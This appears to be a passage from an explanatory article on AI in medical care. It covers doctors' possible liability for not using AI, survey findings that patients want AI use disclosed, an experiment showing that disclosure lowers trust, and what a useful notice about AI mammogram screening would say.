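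The law could eventually give patients something close to a right to have AI used in their care. An AMA brief on state policy lists doctors' possible liability for not using AI alongside their liability for using it. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them. Courts usually give more weight to normal practice when they judge doctors. But if AI became part of normal practice, a patient whose cancer it would have found could argue that the doctor was negligent not to use it.

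### What patients say they want

Most US adults want to be told when AI is involved in their care. In a national survey published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, about 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted to be told, and about 5% said "not at all true". In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. These surveys asked about AI in general, and people may feel differently about a particular tool once they know what it does and who checks it.

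Doctors who disclose that they use AI may lose some of their patients' trust. In a 2025 experiment by Reis, Reis and Kunde, 1,276 US adults saw advertisements for a family doctor. They rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even if the doctor used it only for administration. A doctor who discloses AI use voluntarily could therefore lose patients to one who uses the same software without saying so. A legal duty for all doctors to disclose it would remove that disadvantage.

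A notice with only the words "we use AI" would satisfy some of these laws, but Maria would learn almost nothing from it. A more useful notice would explain that software will score her mammogram, that a radiologist will also read it, and that both can miss cancers. It would also advise her to see a doctor about a new lump even if the result is normal, advice that might have mattered most in her case.
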